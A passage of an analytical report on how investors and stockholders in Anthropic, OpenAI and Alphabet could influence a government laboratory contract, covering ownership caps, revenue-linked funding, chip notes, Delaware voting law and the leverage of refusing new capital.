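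Ownership caps further limit the two companies' influence. Google may not own more than 15%, according to Fortune's *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (2026). Google agreed to buy about $10 billion of stock alongside the listing, but the contract allowed for a smaller purchase if the full amount would take it over an ownership limit. Google would then have put the rest into a loan note, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports a 12% cap for Amazon. Amazon owned more than 12% after the listing, so its cap presumably covers only some of its shares.

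The conditions on future funding matter more. Google can make $30 billion of its promised money depend on Anthropic's revenue, though the targets are redacted in the published agreement. If an operating contract took researchers away from the next model and Anthropic missed a target, Google could withhold money even if it had no say over the contract. Whether Anthropic missed the target would depend largely on whether the government's $10 billion a year in reimbursements counted as revenue. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, urges investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. Investors should also test whether a commitment to public work would survive one.

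Amazon's funding is less likely to be affected because it depends on computing capacity. In June 2026, Amazon had $15 billion left to provide under a facility capped at $20 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* notes that the facility expires 30 months after what the agreement calls a liquidity event. If the listing was such an event, the facility would expire in May 2029.

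Anthropic's suppliers also have rights as lenders. Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of its chip rent in notes instead of cash. The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if issued during what the agreement calls a breach period. On the full amount, the higher rate would add about $1.7 billion a year in interest. Before moving any of those chips to a government laboratory, the board should check that the move would not breach the lease.

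### When stockholders get a vote

A contract to run a laboratory would not normally need a stockholder vote at any of the three companies. Section 271 of Delaware's corporation statute requires a vote only when a company sells, leases or exchanges all or substantially all of its assets. In *Hollinger v. Hollinger International* (2004), the Court of Chancery held that a newspaper company could sell its *Telegraph* group, which made up roughly half its value, without a vote because "substantially all" means "essentially everything".

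Neither lending researchers nor granting an ordinary licence to use Claude would transfer assets in this sense, but an exclusive licence that left Anthropic unable to sell its own models probably would. Investors could argue that the company-wide commitment amounted to leasing the whole business to the government, but that argument is weaker than abdication because the company would keep its assets and revenue.

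Investors would have to vote if the contract required a charter amendment. The board must propose any amendment first, so investors cannot use one to ban government work against the directors' wishes. Nasdaq's rules also require a vote before a company privately issues discounted shares equal to 20% or more of its stock. The 9.9% stake that Intel gave the government was well below that threshold.

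| Decision | Alphabet | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electing directors | Page and Brin | The trust elects most, Founder LLC the rest | OpenAI Foundation |
| Amending the charter, once the board proposes it | Page and Brin | Founder LLC, sometimes with a separate class vote | Stockholders, with the Foundation's consent for some changes |
| Selling substantially all assets | Page and Brin | Founder LLC | Stockholders, with the Foundation's consent |
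| Advisory proposals | Any eligible investor can propose, but the founders can defeat them | The same, with control held by Founder LLC | Not available under SEC rules until it lists |

OpenAI is the only one of the three where outside investors might block a sale of substantially all assets. The Foundation holds 26%, well short of a majority, so it would need the support of Microsoft or many smaller investors to approve a sale.

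The founders' promised gifts of stock may not make the votes at Anthropic more independent. Rijo found in the filing that two charities that own Anthropic stock have already given Dario Amodei their votes through irrevocable proxies.

Advisory proposals are non-binding and slow. To submit one under the SEC's 2020 thresholds, an investor must have held at least $25,000 of stock for a year, or as little as $2,000 for three years. People who bought Anthropic shares in the listing could not submit a proposal until November 2027, and the SEC has been considering further limits. A proposal could still ask the board to publish the laboratory's yearly cost, which investors would otherwise have to estimate.

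### Selling shares and refusing new money

Investors can sell listed stock, but selling takes no money from the company. A lower share price does make it more expensive for the company to raise capital and pay employees in stock. The $14 billion cost of the fee-paying contract is less than 1% of Anthropic's market value and less than 0.4% of Alphabet's, so its direct effect on the share price would be too small to distinguish from ordinary daily movements. The price would fall further if investors thought the contract was the first step towards state control.

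Refusing new capital is a stronger threat, at least at OpenAI, which still depends on outside money. Investors have used funding to change its structure before. In 2024 they provided $6.6 billion that would have become debt if OpenAI had not restructured (Gioino, 2026, *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*). SoftBank later reserved the right to halve a $40 billion investment on similar grounds.

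A new investor could demand that OpenAI get the investor's consent before signing any operating contract. Section 122(18) allows such promises, but this one might conflict with OpenAI's charter, which requires directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues. If signing the contract was such an issue, the directors could not let an investor reject it to protect the investor's returns. A consent right limited to fees, staffing and computing would be less likely to conflict with the charter.

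Anthropic is under less pressure. By Mowshowitz's count, it had $131 billion on hand before the listing. Even together with the money it raised in November, that would cover less than a third of its computing commitments, so investors may gain leverage later in the decade if revenue does not cover the rest.

Some of Anthropic's investors would have little reason to object. Seven of its suppliers bought $26 billion of stock in the private sale (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic, Adding it Up*), and a government laboratory that needed more chips might be good for their main business. Alphabet's investors have no comparable funding to withhold, because the company can pay for most of its AI work from profits.

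The government could also weaken investors' threat to withhold funding by providing money itself. It would already be paying the laboratory's costs, and it could buy shares as it did at Intel. Investors who refused to put in more money would also risk their existing stakes, and might give in first.

### Which routes could change the outcome

The table ranks the routes by how likely they are to affect a laboratory contract.

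| Route | Who can use it | Speed | Could it stop a signed contract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing new capital, or demanding a consent right for it | Large investors, mainly at OpenAI | Weeks, during a funding round | Not directly, but the board might use an exit clause |
| Holding back promised money | Google, at Anthropic | When Anthropic misses a target | Not directly |
| Securities suit | Buyers who were misled and lost money | Years | No |
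| Selling shares | Any investor in Alphabet or Anthropic | Immediate | Very unlikely |
| Advisory proposal | Eligible investors in Alphabet, and later Anthropic | A year or more | No |
| Compulsory vote | Voting stockholders | Before the deal closes | Only if the law required a vote and the company skipped it |

The compulsory vote comes last because a laboratory contract would rarely require one. It would rank higher for the company-wide commitment, because that deal might be valid only with a charter amendment.

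OpenAI's investors should negotiate any consent right before the company goes public. A fund investing $5 billion can ask for special terms, but someone buying shares on the stock market has to accept the charter as it is.
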